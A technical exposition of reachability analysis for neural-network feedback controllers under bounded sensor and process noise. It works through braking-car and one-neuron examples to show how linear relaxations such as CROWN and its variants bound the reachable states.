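# Bounding the reachable sets of systems controlled by neural networks from noisy observations

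## The feedback loop, its noise and its reachable sets

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network computes the control input from measurements of the system's state. The physical system being controlled, such as a car or a quadrotor, is called the plant. Each input changes the state that the sensors measure next, so an error in one reading can still affect the system many steps later. Reachability analysis computes, for each time step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could be in. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the system is safe for as many steps as the computation covers, provided the sensor errors stay within limits fixed in advance.

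Such loops have several names, including "neural network control systems" and, in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), "neural feedback systems". Most methods work forwards, starting from the system's possible initial states and computing the states it can reach.

### Once round the loop

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied a car that must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, in metres, and the speed s, in metres per second. In each 0.05-second step, the distance falls by 0.05 × s and the speed falls by 0.05 × a. The deceleration a equals 0.009u + 0.0042, where u is the braking force that the network outputs. Their network takes camera images as input. We can simplify the example by replacing the camera with a range sensor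 that measures the distance to within 0.4 metres, and by assuming that the speed reading is exact.

Suppose the car is 20 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second, and the range sensor reports 20.4 metres. The network receives the pair (20.4, 10) as its observation and outputs, say, u = 500, which gives a deceleration of about 4.5 metres per second squared. One step later the car is 19.5 metres away and has slowed to 9.775 metres per second. The sensors then measure again, and the loop repeats.

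If the sensor had reported 19.6 metres, the network might have output 520, and the new speed would have been 9.766. The noise affects the car only through the network's input, which changes the braking and therefore the speed. The distance differs only after one further step, by less than half a millimetre.

### The model

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe such a loop with three equations:

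x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c + w(t)

y(t) = Cᵀ x(t) + v(t)

u(t) = π(y(t))

The vector x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the control input and y(t) is the observation. The matrix A carries the state forward when there is no control, and B turns the control input into a change of state. The vector c holds known outside influences. The matrix Cᵀ picks out, or mixes, the parts of the state that the sensors measure. The network computes the function π. The process noise w(t) disturbs the state itself, and the measurement noise v(t) is the error in the observation.

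For the braking car, x is the pair (d, s). The rows of A are (1, −0.05) and (0, 1), B is the column (0, −0.00045), and c is (0, −0.00021). B and c come from multiplying the deceleration formula by the 0.05-second step. Cᵀ is the identity matrix because the network receives both distance and speed. If it received only the distance, Cᵀ would be the row (1, 0). Process noise could represent a gust of wind or a slope in the road.

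The matrices may change from step to step, but the analyst has to know them. The model doesn't cover errors in A or B, which Everett and colleagues leave to future work.

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a fixed activation function to every coordinate. In a ReLU network, the activation function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits it so that the output can take either sign.

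The controller π depends only on the current observation, so it cannot average out measurement errors over several readings.

### Noise within limits

The model confines v(t) and w(t) to boxes, so each coordinate has a known minimum and maximum. In the car example, the first coordinate of v lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the second is zero. In a quadrotor experiment, Everett and colleagues allowed ±0.001 on each of six readings and ±0.005 on each of the six state coordinates.

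Everett and colleagues describe the noise as a random draw at every step from an unknown distribution with known limits, but their bounds use only the limits. The bounds therefore hold for any sequence of errors within those limits. The errors may be random and independent, or they may come from a badly calibrated sensor that reads 0.4 metres too long every time, or from an adversary who picks the most harmful error at each step.

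These cases have quite different effects. If the gap between the two outputs above, 500 and 520, persists for one second, or 20 steps, the car whose sensor always reads long ends up about 0.18 metres per second faster and about nine centimetres closer to the obstacle than the car whose sensor always reads short. Random errors would mostly cancel. A set that covers every sequence has to be large enough for the constant bias, even if the engineer is fairly sure that the errors are random.

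Whether this is too pessimistic depends on the use. *Probabilistic Optimal Estimation and Filtering under Uncertainty* (2012) acknowledges that worst-case bounds are more pessimistic than statistical ones, but justifies them as a guard against the worst case, however unlikely. Bounded errors also have a long history in control theory. *Exact recursive estimation of linear systems subject to bounded disturbances* (2014) treats finding all states of a linear system that are consistent with its noisy measurements as a classical problem. Reachability analysis is a different task, because an estimator can rule out states using readings it already has, while reachability analysis must allow for every possible future reading.

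The assumption fails for unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, because no finite box is certain to contain it. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees that hold with high probability under unbounded noise for the related problem of estimating a system's parameters. Similarly, if the noise in a feedback loop leaves its box with probability at most p at each step, then bounds over N steps hold with probability at least 1 − Np.

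### Reachable sets and outer bounds

Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states. The reachable set R(t) contains every state that the system can occupy at step t, over every allowed start and every allowed noise sequence. A recursion defines it:

R(0) = X₀

R(t+1) = { A x + B π(Cᵀx + v) + c + w : x in R(t), v and w in their boxes }

The next reachable set consists of every state that can result from combining a state in the current set with a possible pair of errors. This recursion is exact because the noise at one step doesn't restrict the noise at the next. If the true error were a constant bias, the recursion would allow sequences that never occur, but it would still include all the real ones.

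An outer bound is a computed set that is certain to contain R(t). A method is sound if its outer bounds never omit a reachable state. An outer bound's conservatism is the amount by which it exceeds the true reachable set. If every state in a sound method's outer bounds satisfies a requirement, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, this proves that every reachable state satisfies it too. Conservatism limits how often such a proof succeeds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan's *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* examines two versions of an automated insulin controller, each working from a noisy glucose sensor. For one version, the outer bounds prove that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, the analysis cannot establish that limit, so the patient's glucose may or may not exceed it.

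The usual compact way to represent these sets on a computer is as polytopes, which are regions defined by linear inequalities. In matrix form, a polytope is the set of all x with A_out x ≤ b_out, where each row gives one inequality. The flat face that an inequality contributes is called a facet. A box is a polytope in which every inequality limits a single coordinate. In the method of Everett and colleagues, the analyst fixes the rows of A_out, which determine the directions the facets face, and the computation finds how far out each facet has to lie.

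The choice of shape matters even for the braking car. Start it from the single state (20, 10), and suppose that at each of the first two steps the network can output any value from 500 to 520, depending on the sensor error. After one step the distance is exactly 19.5 metres and the speed lies somewhere between 9.766 and 9.775. After two steps both coordinates vary, and they vary together: a car that braked less at first is now closer and tends to be faster. The reachable set is a thin slanted parallelogram. The smallest box around it has twice its area, because the box also admits cars that are both at their closest and at their slowest, which no noise sequence produces. Two slanted facets, which keep 20d + s between about 389.766 and 389.775, remove the excess entirely. (The quantities are tiny here. After many steps, with a wide set of starting states, they need not be.)

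### What simulation can miss

An alternative is to simulate the loop many times with random starts and random noise. Simulation is good at finding failures, since one simulated collision shows that the modelled system is unsafe, but a failure may still exist when the simulations find none. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class the deliberate search for such counterexamples as falsification and note that its guarantees are weaker than those of verification.

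Random simulation can miss rare behaviour. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system that switches between four modes under a random disturbance, and only 6 of 5,000 runs entered one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations revealed no violation, although a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

Measurement noise makes the problem worse, because every step adds another error to sample. Suppose the car collides only if the error in the measured distance stays in the top tenth of its range for 20 steps in a row. Independent uniform sampling produces such a run with probability 10⁻²⁰, so no feasible number of simulations is likely to include one. A sensor miscalibrated by that much produces it every time, and although testers can simulate a constant bias deliberately, such tests cover only the error patterns that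 somebody thought of.

Cai and colleagues divided the braking car's states into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from each. The simulations showed that 3,463 cells were unsafe. They called the rest "candidate safe cells" because these still needed a proof of safety.

### Why exact sets are usually out of reach

Sampling can miss parts of the reachable set, but the set can in principle be computed exactly if the plant is linear, the controller is a ReLU network and the number of steps is fixed. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) recall in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that a ReLU network maps a region with flat sides to a finite union of such regions. This still holds with noise bounded by a box, because the noise only adds coordinates to the input region.

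The difficulty is the number of pieces. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and each combination of these behaviors gives a different linear function. Fifty neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations (about 10¹⁵), though many may never occur. The next step of the loop must start from every piece that does occur. Even for a single pass through the network, deciding whether some input in a given polytope leads to an output in another is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

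Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every ReLU network whether the loop ever reaches a target set. This holds even when the plant just returns the control input as the next state. Their proof builds a network with three inputs and three outputs that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a very simple model of a computer. The three numbers hold the current program line and the two counters. Running the loop runs the program, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

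Nonlinear plants make exact reachability undecidable whatever the controller, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives as its reason for aiming at a sound approximation. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) does compute exact one-step sets for a linear plant in time polynomial in the number of neurons, but only for one special network architecture. For ordinary networks, the practical course is to accept some conservatism and try to keep it small.

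### Origins

Reachability tools such as HyTech, SpaceEx and CORA grew out of the formal study of systems that combine continuous motion with switching, which began in the early 1990s. At first they did not handle neural networks in the loop. Methods for network controllers appeared around 2019, among them ReachNN, Verisig and the method that Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) presented in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*. This last method replaces the network locally with a polynomial plus a rigorous error interval. On one benchmark its bounds remained usable beyond 20 control steps, while a method that tracked only the range of the network's output failed after two. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) used output ranges, refined with simulations, to prove that a car under network cruise control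 keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes hard. In the same year Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced Reach-SDP, which bounds each step with a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that gives tight bounds but is slow to solve. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the semidefinite program with a much faster linear program and included bounded measurement and process noise in the formulation. They extended the method later that year with Sun as a fourth author. Larger networks and nonlinear plants are still hard to handle, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability the central obstacle.

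## Bounding the network's output over every possible observation

To bound the plant's next state, an analyst must first know which control inputs the network can produce, and these depend on the observations it can receive. Measurement noise widens the range of observations and makes the network harder to approximate over that range.

### From states to observations

Suppose the state lies in a box with centre x₀ and radius r, where r lists how far each coordinate can be from its central value. Each reading is a weighted sum of state coordinates plus an error. A coordinate with weight c and radius r can shift the reading by up to |c|r, and in the worst case all the coordinates shift it the same way. The observations therefore lie in a box with

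centre ŷ = Cᵀx₀ + (v_max + v_min)/2

radius ρ = |Cᵀ| r + (v_max − v_min)/2

where |Cᵀ| holds the absolute values of the entries of Cᵀ, and v_min and v_max are the limits of the noise. The midpoint term matters when the limits are lopsided. A range sensor whose error lies between −0.1 and 0.7 metres shifts the centre by 0.3 metres.

The braking car's distance is between 19.4 and 20.6 metres, and its speed is between 9 and 11 metres per second. The distance reading can be off by up to 0.4 metres, so the measured distance lies between 19 and 21 metres, while the measured speed lies between 9 and 11 metres per second. If a single sensor instead reported d − 0.5s, with the same error, its reading would have radius 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5. Without the absolute value, the uncertainty in speed would wrongly cancel most of the uncertainty in distance. Everett and colleagues print a formula that leaves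 |Cᵀ| out of the radius and multiplies the noise midpoint by Cᵀ. Their formula agrees with the one above when Cᵀ is the identity matrix, but for a sensor that doubles a coordinate it gives too small a range, and the resulting bounds might not be sound.

When Cᵀ is the identity, the box is exactly the observation range, the set of all observations possible for these states and errors. Otherwise, the box may be larger. For example, if two sensors both measure the distance to within 0.4 metres, their readings cannot differ by more than 0.8 metres, but the box includes pairs that differ by 2 metres.

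### One ReLU at a time

The next step is to enclose the network's output between two linear functions of the observation. In a ReLU network, only the activation function needs linear bounds, because everything else is already linear. Let z be the input to one neuron's ReLU, with known bounds l ≤ z ≤ u.

If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off, and ReLU(z) = 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided (the literature says "unstable"), and two straight lines enclose the bent graph:

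k z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope k between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the graph's two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above this line. The lower line, kz, passes through the origin. Any slope k from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, because kz is then at most z for positive z and at most zero for negative z.

This freedom in k is central to CROWN, a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). They choose k to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU graph, which is kl²/2 + (1 − k)u²/2. The area is linear in k, so its minimum is at one end of k's range, with k = 1 if u is at least |l| and k = 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, gave both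 lines the slope u/(u − l). On two large classifiers, the bounds from CROWN's choice could certify input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's could, and took at most about twice the computing time.

### Backwards through the layers

CROWN combines the lines for individual neurons by working from the output back to the input. To find an upper bound on one output of the controller, it starts with the last layer, where the output equals p·h + q. Here h is the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer, p is the vector of their weights and q is the bias.

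Each entry of h is the ReLU of some z. Where its weight in p is positive, replace it with its upper line. Where the weight is negative, use the lower line, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. This gives an upper bound that is linear in z. Now z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, so substituting that sum gives a bound of the original form, one layer earlier. Repeating the two steps leads back to the observation y. Swapping the roles of the lines gives the lower bound, and together they form the network's linear relaxation:

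Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α, for every y in the box of observations.

The matrices Φ and Ψ have one row per control input, and the vectors β and α hold the constant terms. A linear function reaches its minimum and maximum over a box at corners, so the output stays between Φŷ − |Φ|ρ + β and Ψŷ + |Ψ|ρ + α.

The procedure needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. In the first layer, they come directly from the observation box. CROWN treats each neuron in a later layer as the output of a shorter network and runs the same backward pass on it. These extra passes account for most of the computation, which grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons each. By that formula, a controller with three layers of 50 neurons needs on the order of a million multiplications. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. A single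 backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

### A network small enough to bound by hand

Let y₁ be the car's measured distance minus 20 and y₂ its measured speed minus 10. For the states and noise above, both lie between −1 and 1. Consider a two-layer network with weights that make the arithmetic easy, if not the driving good:

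z₁ = 1 − y₁ + y₂

z₂ = y₁ + y₂ − 1

π(y) = 2 ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The output is the braking force relative to a fixed level. Over the box, z₁ ranges from −1 to 3 and z₂ from −3 to 1, so each neuron can be active or inactive. The upper lines are ¾(z₁ + 1) for the first neuron and ¼(z₂ + 3) for the second. The area rule gives the first neuron a lower slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0.

For the upper bound, the first neuron has a positive weight and takes its upper line. The second has a negative weight and takes its lower line, which is zero:

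π(y) ≤ 2 × ¾(z₁ + 1) = 3 − 1.5y₁ + 1.5y₂

For the lower bound, the choices swap:

π(y) ≥ 2z₁ − ¼(z₂ + 3) = 1.5 − 2.25y₁ + 1.75y₂

So Ψ = (−1.5, 1.5) and α = 3, while Φ = (−2.25, 1.75) and β = 1.5. Over the whole box, these functions bound the output between −2.5 and 6. The true output ranges from 0 to 6, so the upper bound is exact but the lower bound is 2.5 too low.

Interval arithmetic is simpler and passes ranges forward through the network. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 6. In this example the interval has a better lower limit than the linear bounds, although Li and colleagues describe backward linear bounds as much tighter than such intervals. The linear functions also relate the output to the observation. When the car is close and fast, at y = (−1, 1), they bound the braking between 5.5 and 6, while the interval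 remains −1 to 6. This relation makes the relaxation useful once the plant's equations enter the calculation.

### What noise costs

Suppose now that the distance sensor is perfect, so that y₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.6. At y = (0, 0) the network still outputs 2, but z₁ now ranges only from −0.6 to 2.6 and z₂ from −2.6 to 0.6, so the lines fit more closely. At this observation, the relaxation bounds the output between 1.7 and 2.6, compared with 1.5 and 3 for the noisy sensor.

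Noise therefore loosens the bound even at an observation that contains no error, because the lines have to hold over the whole box and a larger box forces them apart. If the speed is also known to within 0.4 metres per second and the sensor is perfect, z₁ is never negative and z₂ is never positive, so both neurons are decided and the relaxation is exact. An error of ±0.4 metres in the distance makes both neurons undecided and creates a gap of 0.6 at y = (0, 0).

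For an undecided neuron, the upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). This gap starts at zero when the range first crosses zero and grows as either end moves outwards. In deeper networks the gaps compound, because looser lines in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which loosens the lines there too. The output bounds depend on the size of the input change in a complicated enough way that Zhang and colleagues found no explicit formula for the largest change they could certify, so they used a binary search.

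### Choosing better slopes

The lower limit of −2.5 in the example comes from a poor choice of slope. If the first neuron's lower line has slope k instead of 1, the smallest value of the lower bound is −0.5 − 2k for k above 1/8 and −1 + 2k for smaller k. The best choice is k = 1/8, which raises the limit to −0.75. The area rule gives the line closest to the ReLU graph, but not the tightest final bound. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) makes this point about activation functions in general.

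*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. Its method is now known as α-CROWN, after the paper's symbol for the slopes (unrelated to the constant term α above). The method computes how the final bound changes with each slope, adjusts all the slopes to improve the bound, and moves any that leave the interval from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Every slope in the interval is valid, so the computation can stop at any time and still return a sound bound. Each round of adjustment requires a full backward pass, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

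A linear program can use the lower lines z and 0 together, but with the same ranges for the hidden neurons, its bound only matches the one from the best slopes, as in the example. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes that determine those ranges, while the linear program has to take the ranges as fixed. Xu and colleagues found that this could make their optimised bounds tighter than the linear program's, and that computing them could take a tenth or a hundredth of the time.

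Optimising the slopes to raise the lower bound's minimum can loosen the bound at other observations, which is a drawback for feedback loops. In the example, k = 1/8 changes the lower bound to −0.25 − 0.5y₁. This flatter function has a higher minimum, but at y = (−1, 1), where the true output is 6, its value falls from 5.5 to 0.25. An analyst who needs the connection between observation and braking should optimise the slopes for the quantity that matters, such as the position of a facet of the set bounding the next state.

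Even the best slopes give a bound of −0.75 instead of 0, because the lines have to hold for every pair (z₁, z₂) in the box of hidden values, including z₁ = −1 with z₂ = 1, which no observation produces. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call this geometric loss. They reduce it by using semidefinite constraints to track how the hidden values depend on the previous layer. Their experiments cover errors limited in total Euclidean length, which boxes fit especially badly. Sensor errors with a separate limit on each reading do form a box at first, but the next layer generally turns it into a slanted shape.

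### Splitting a neuron

Branch and bound removes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. It picks an undecided neuron and considers "on" and "off" separately, since the neuron is exactly linear in each case. If the requirement holds in every case, it holds for the whole problem.

Suppose the braking must never fall below the fixed level, so π(y) ≥ 0. In the case where the first neuron is on, the bound is again 2z₁ − ¼(z₂ + 3), and its minimum over the box is still −2.5. This minimum occurs at y = (1, −1), where z₁ = −1, so the observation doesn't belong to this case. Ordinary CROWN sets the neuron to "on" but cannot exclude such observations.

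β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, adds the missing condition to the backward pass. Since z₁ ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting μz₁ for any μ ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. (Wang and colleagues write β for the multiplier μ.) Taking μ = 1.75 leaves −0.25 − 0.5y₁, whose minimum is −0.75. Splitting the second neuron as well finishes this case:

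- If the second neuron is on, the output is 2z₁ − z₂. Subtracting another z₂ gives 4 − 4y₁, which is never negative.
- If it is off, the output is 2z₁, and subtracting 2z₁ gives zero.

In the remaining case, the first neuron is off and z₁ ≤ 0. Since z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ is at most z₂ − z₁ = 2y₁ − 2, which is never positive. The second neuron is therefore also off, and the output is zero. Together, the three cases prove that π(y) ≥ 0 throughout the box.

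Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, and for fixed multipliers the computation grows with network size in the same way as CROWN's. Wang and colleagues adjust the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. They also prove that the method is complete, meaning that with enough time it can decide any such question about a ReLU network. The earlier method of Xu and colleagues still needed an occasional linear program to detect contradictory combinations of splits.

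On 200 images of handwritten digits, plain CROWN proved for 1% that no pixel change within a set limit could alter one network's answer, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5%, taking about 21 seconds per image. A search for counterexamples showed that no method could exceed 76.5%. But the number of cases can double with every split. Chiu and colleagues also note that splitting usually becomes less effective as the input range widens and more neurons become undecided. Noisier sensors therefore also tend to increase the computation that splitting needs. Akinwande and colleagues apply such splitting to a whole trajectory at once.

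### Smooth activation functions

Many controllers use tanh or the sigmoid instead of ReLU, which changes the bounding lines but not the backward pass. Both functions bend upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. So if the range of z is entirely positive, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line is the chord between the end points. If the range is entirely negative, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

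When the range includes zero, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line from the left end point so that it touches the curve at some d ≥ 0, which they find by binary search. For tanh between −1 and 1, the upper line touches at about 0.46 and has a slope of about 0.82. They draw the lower line from the right end point in the same way. If a line would touch the curve outside the range, they use the chord instead. In their experiments, such functions took only about 20% longer to handle than ReLU.

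These lines can also be optimised. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive lines that rotate around the sigmoid as a parameter changes, and tune this parameter much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

Splitting helps less with smooth activations, because each piece is still curved. There is also no obvious place to cut, whereas a ReLU should always be cut at zero. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose the cut that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on its two sides. They compute the best cuts for many ranges in advance and look them up during verification. On a network with sine activations, their full method raised the share of properties proved from 4% to 60%.

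### Software for control problems

The program α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it placed first among the competition's 13 tools. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. A result that holds only by a tiny margin may therefore not hold when the network runs on a computer.

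The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows control engineers how to use the program. The program accepts any function built from supported operations, which include multiplication, division and sines as well as the usual network layers. A single calculation can therefore cover both the network and the plant's equations.

For control problems, the tutorial mainly splits the range of inputs rather than individual neurons. It suggests cutting the coordinate with the largest product of the lower bound's coefficient and the width of the range. In the two-neuron example this is y₁, whose product is 2.25 × 2 = 4.5, compared with 1.75 × 2 = 3.5 for y₂. Cutting at y₁ = 0 makes the relaxation exact on the half where y₁ ≤ 0, because the first neuron is always on there and the second is always off. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works best for controllers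 that read only a few sensors. Tens of thousands of pieces can fit on one graphics processor at a time.

The tutorial's controllers take the exact state as input. To include measurement noise, an analyst can give the program the state x and the error v as separate inputs and have it compute Cᵀx + v. This also removes the looseness in the bound that arises when several sensors measure the same quantity. If a neuron subtracts one of the two distance readings described earlier from the other, the box of observations allows differences from −2 to 2 metres. With x and v as inputs, the distance cancels, leaving only the difference between the errors, which ranges from −0.8 to 0.8 metres.

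## Bounding the next state

Suppose a set X contains every state the plant could be in now. The linear relaxation bounds the control inputs that the network can produce for each observation. The plant's equations turn these bounds into bounds on the next state from any state in X.

Let the row vector a be the normal of one facet of the next polytope, meaning the direction in which it faces. The facet must lie at least as far out as

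b* = max a x(t+1), over every x(t) in X and every v(t) and w(t) within their limits.

For the braking car and a = (0, 1), b* is the highest speed the car could have one step later. Finding b* exactly requires solving an optimisation problem that includes the network, which is usually too slow. Everett and colleagues instead compute a number γ that is guaranteed to be at least b*, so the resulting polytope is an outer bound.

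Maximization also gives the lower limits, because the minimum of a x(t+1) is minus the maximum of −a x(t+1). The same calculation therefore places all 2n facets of an n-dimensional box, two for each coordinate.

### Choosing a line for each control

With the plant's equation written out, the quantity to bound is

a x(t+1) = a A x + a B π(y) + a c + a w.

The network appears only in the term a B π(y). Each entry of the row vector aB is the amount that one extra unit of the corresponding control pushes the next state in the direction a. If the entry is positive, the worst case is a large control, so the analyst replaces that control with its upper line, Ψy + α. If the entry is negative, the worst case is a small control, so the analyst uses the lower line, Φy + β. If the entry is zero, the control has no effect on this facet and either line will do.

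Let Y be the matrix whose rows are the chosen slopes, and let G be the vector of the chosen constants. Then

a B π(y) ≤ a B (Y y + G), for every observation y in the box that the relaxation covers.

The quadrotor of Everett and colleagues shows how the choice works with several controls. Its three controls are the tangent of the pitch angle, the tangent of the roll angle and the thrust. More pitch increases the velocity along the first horizontal axis, so the facet that limits this velocity from above uses the upper line for pitch. More roll decreases the velocity along the second, so the facet that limits that velocity from above uses the lower line for roll. A slanted facet that limits the sum of the two velocities from above uses both lines.

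The proof describes the same choice in terms of controllers. The relaxation allows any controller whose outputs stay between the two lines, and the affine controller Yy + G is the one that moves the next state furthest in the direction a. This worst-case controller is usually not the real network, and it can be different for every facet.

### Separating the state from the noise

The observation is y = Cᵀx + v. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

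a x(t+1) ≤ a(A + B Y Cᵀ) x + a B Y v + a w + a(B G + c).

The inequality holds for every x in X and every v within its limits, because the resulting observation always lies in the box where the lines are valid. The matrix A + BYCᵀ is the closed-loop matrix of a linear plant under linear feedback with gain Y. It combines the current state's direct effect on the next state, through the plant, with its indirect effect through the network's output, which depends on the observation. These effects often act in opposite directions, and adding them before maximising lets them cancel.

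The first term on the right depends only on the state, the second only on the measurement noise and the third only on the process noise. The last term is known. Since x, v and w vary independently, maximizing each term separately and adding the results gives the exact maximum of the sum.

Finding the worst noise is then simple. Each entry of v takes its upper limit where the matching entry of aBY is positive, and its lower limit where that entry is negative. Each entry of w follows the sign of the matching entry of a in the same way. Writing v* and w* for these worst values, the bound is

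γ = max over x in X of m x, plus n,

where m = a(A + B Y Cᵀ) and n = a B Y v* + a w* + a(B G + c).

The selectors printed in Lemma IV.2 of Everett and colleagues and in the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) use the signs of aBYCᵀ for v and of aB for w. These vectors generally have the wrong number of entries, so the rule here follows the derivation instead.

Process noise shifts the next state directly, whatever the network does, while measurement noise is first multiplied by the slope of the chosen line and then by B. If a reading has an error of up to ±ε, the facet moves outwards by ε times the absolute value of that reading's entry in aBY. A controller that reacts more steeply to a reading therefore passes on more of that reading's noise.

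The relaxation must cover the full range of noisy observations. Computing the lines for perfect readings and then adding the noise term can produce a bound that omits reachable states. Suppose the next state is ReLU(x + v), with x between −1 and 3 and v between −1 and 1. The upper line computed for the range −1 to 3 has a slope of ¾ and would limit the next state to ¾ × (3 + 1 + 1) = 3.75. But a state of 3 with an error of 1 leads to a next state of 4, because the network receives an observation of 4, which is outside the range where the line holds.

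For Gaussian noise, Everett suggests using a confidence interval as the box. A Gaussian error falls outside an interval of four standard deviations on either side of the mean with probability about 6 × 10⁻⁵. For one such sensor over 20 steps, the bounds would hold with probability at least 99.87%.

### Maximising over the current states

The remaining task is to maximise mx over X. If X is a box with centre x₀ and radius r, each coordinate should sit at its upper end where m is positive and at its lower end where m is negative. The answer needs no search:

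γ = m x₀ + |m| r + n,

where |m| r is the sum of each coordinate's radius times the absolute value of its entry in m.

Everett and colleagues derive a more general formula that also covers balls and ellipsoids aligned with the axes. They write each state as x₀ + r ⊙ ζ, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ζ lies in the unit ball of some p-norm. The p-norm is the usual measure of length for p = 2 and the largest absolute entry for p = ∞, which gives a box. The expression to maximise becomes m x₀ plus the product of r ⊙ m and ζ. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of this product is the q-norm of r ⊙ m, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hence

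γ = m x₀ + ‖r ⊙ m‖_q + n.

For a box, p = ∞ and q = 1, so the norm is the sum of absolute values given above. Their lemma states the formula only for finite p, although they use it for boxes. Zhang and colleagues' similar result for a network's output covers every p ≥ 1, including ∞.

If X is a general polytope, given by A_in x ≤ b_in, the maximum is the solution of a linear program:

maximise m x subject to A_in x ≤ b_in.

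A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. When the polytope is bounded, at least one corner attains the maximum, and solvers can find the maximum without listing all the corners. Each facet of the next polytope requires its own linear program because each has its own m. The relaxation also needs a box of observations, which requires two more linear programs for each reading. These find the largest and smallest values of the reading's row of Cᵀx, and the noise then widens that range.

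When X is a box, both methods apply and return the same sets, but the formula is much faster. Everett and colleagues timed them on a double integrator, a standard test system in which a force pushes a point mass along a line. For five steps, the linear programs took 0.229 seconds and the formula took 0.017 seconds. On the quadrotor, which has six state coordinates, the linear programs took 2.375 seconds and the formula took 0.110 seconds. Linear programs with two or six variables involve little arithmetic, so much of the difference probably comes from setting up and calling a solver.

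Everett and colleagues' earlier conference paper had only the linear program, which took 4.89 seconds to bound 12 steps of the quadrotor. Their later paper reports 0.11 seconds for the same number of steps, on a different processor. At such speeds, repeating the calculation for many smaller sets of starting states takes little time.

### A loop with one state and one neuron

In a simple example, the plant's next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x + v), with x between −1 and 3. The network is a single ReLU neuron, A and C are 1, and B is −0.5. The controller pushes the state back towards zero when the reading is positive and applies no control when it is negative.

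Without noise, the observation is x itself. The lines from the usual rule are

y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ ¾(y + 1).

For the upper limit, a = 1 and aB = −0.5. This is negative, so the lower line applies, and the next state is at most x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The largest value is 1.5, at x = 3. For the lower limit, a = −1 and aB = 0.5, so the upper line applies. Minus the next state is at most

−x + 0.5 × ¾(x + 1) = 0.375 − 0.625x,

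which is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1. The next state therefore lies between −1 and 1.5.

This bound is exact. Negative states stay where they are and positive ones halve, so the true set also runs from −1 to 1.5. The upper line is well above the ReLU near zero, but this does not loosen the bound, because the lowest next state comes from x = −1, where the line and the ReLU meet.

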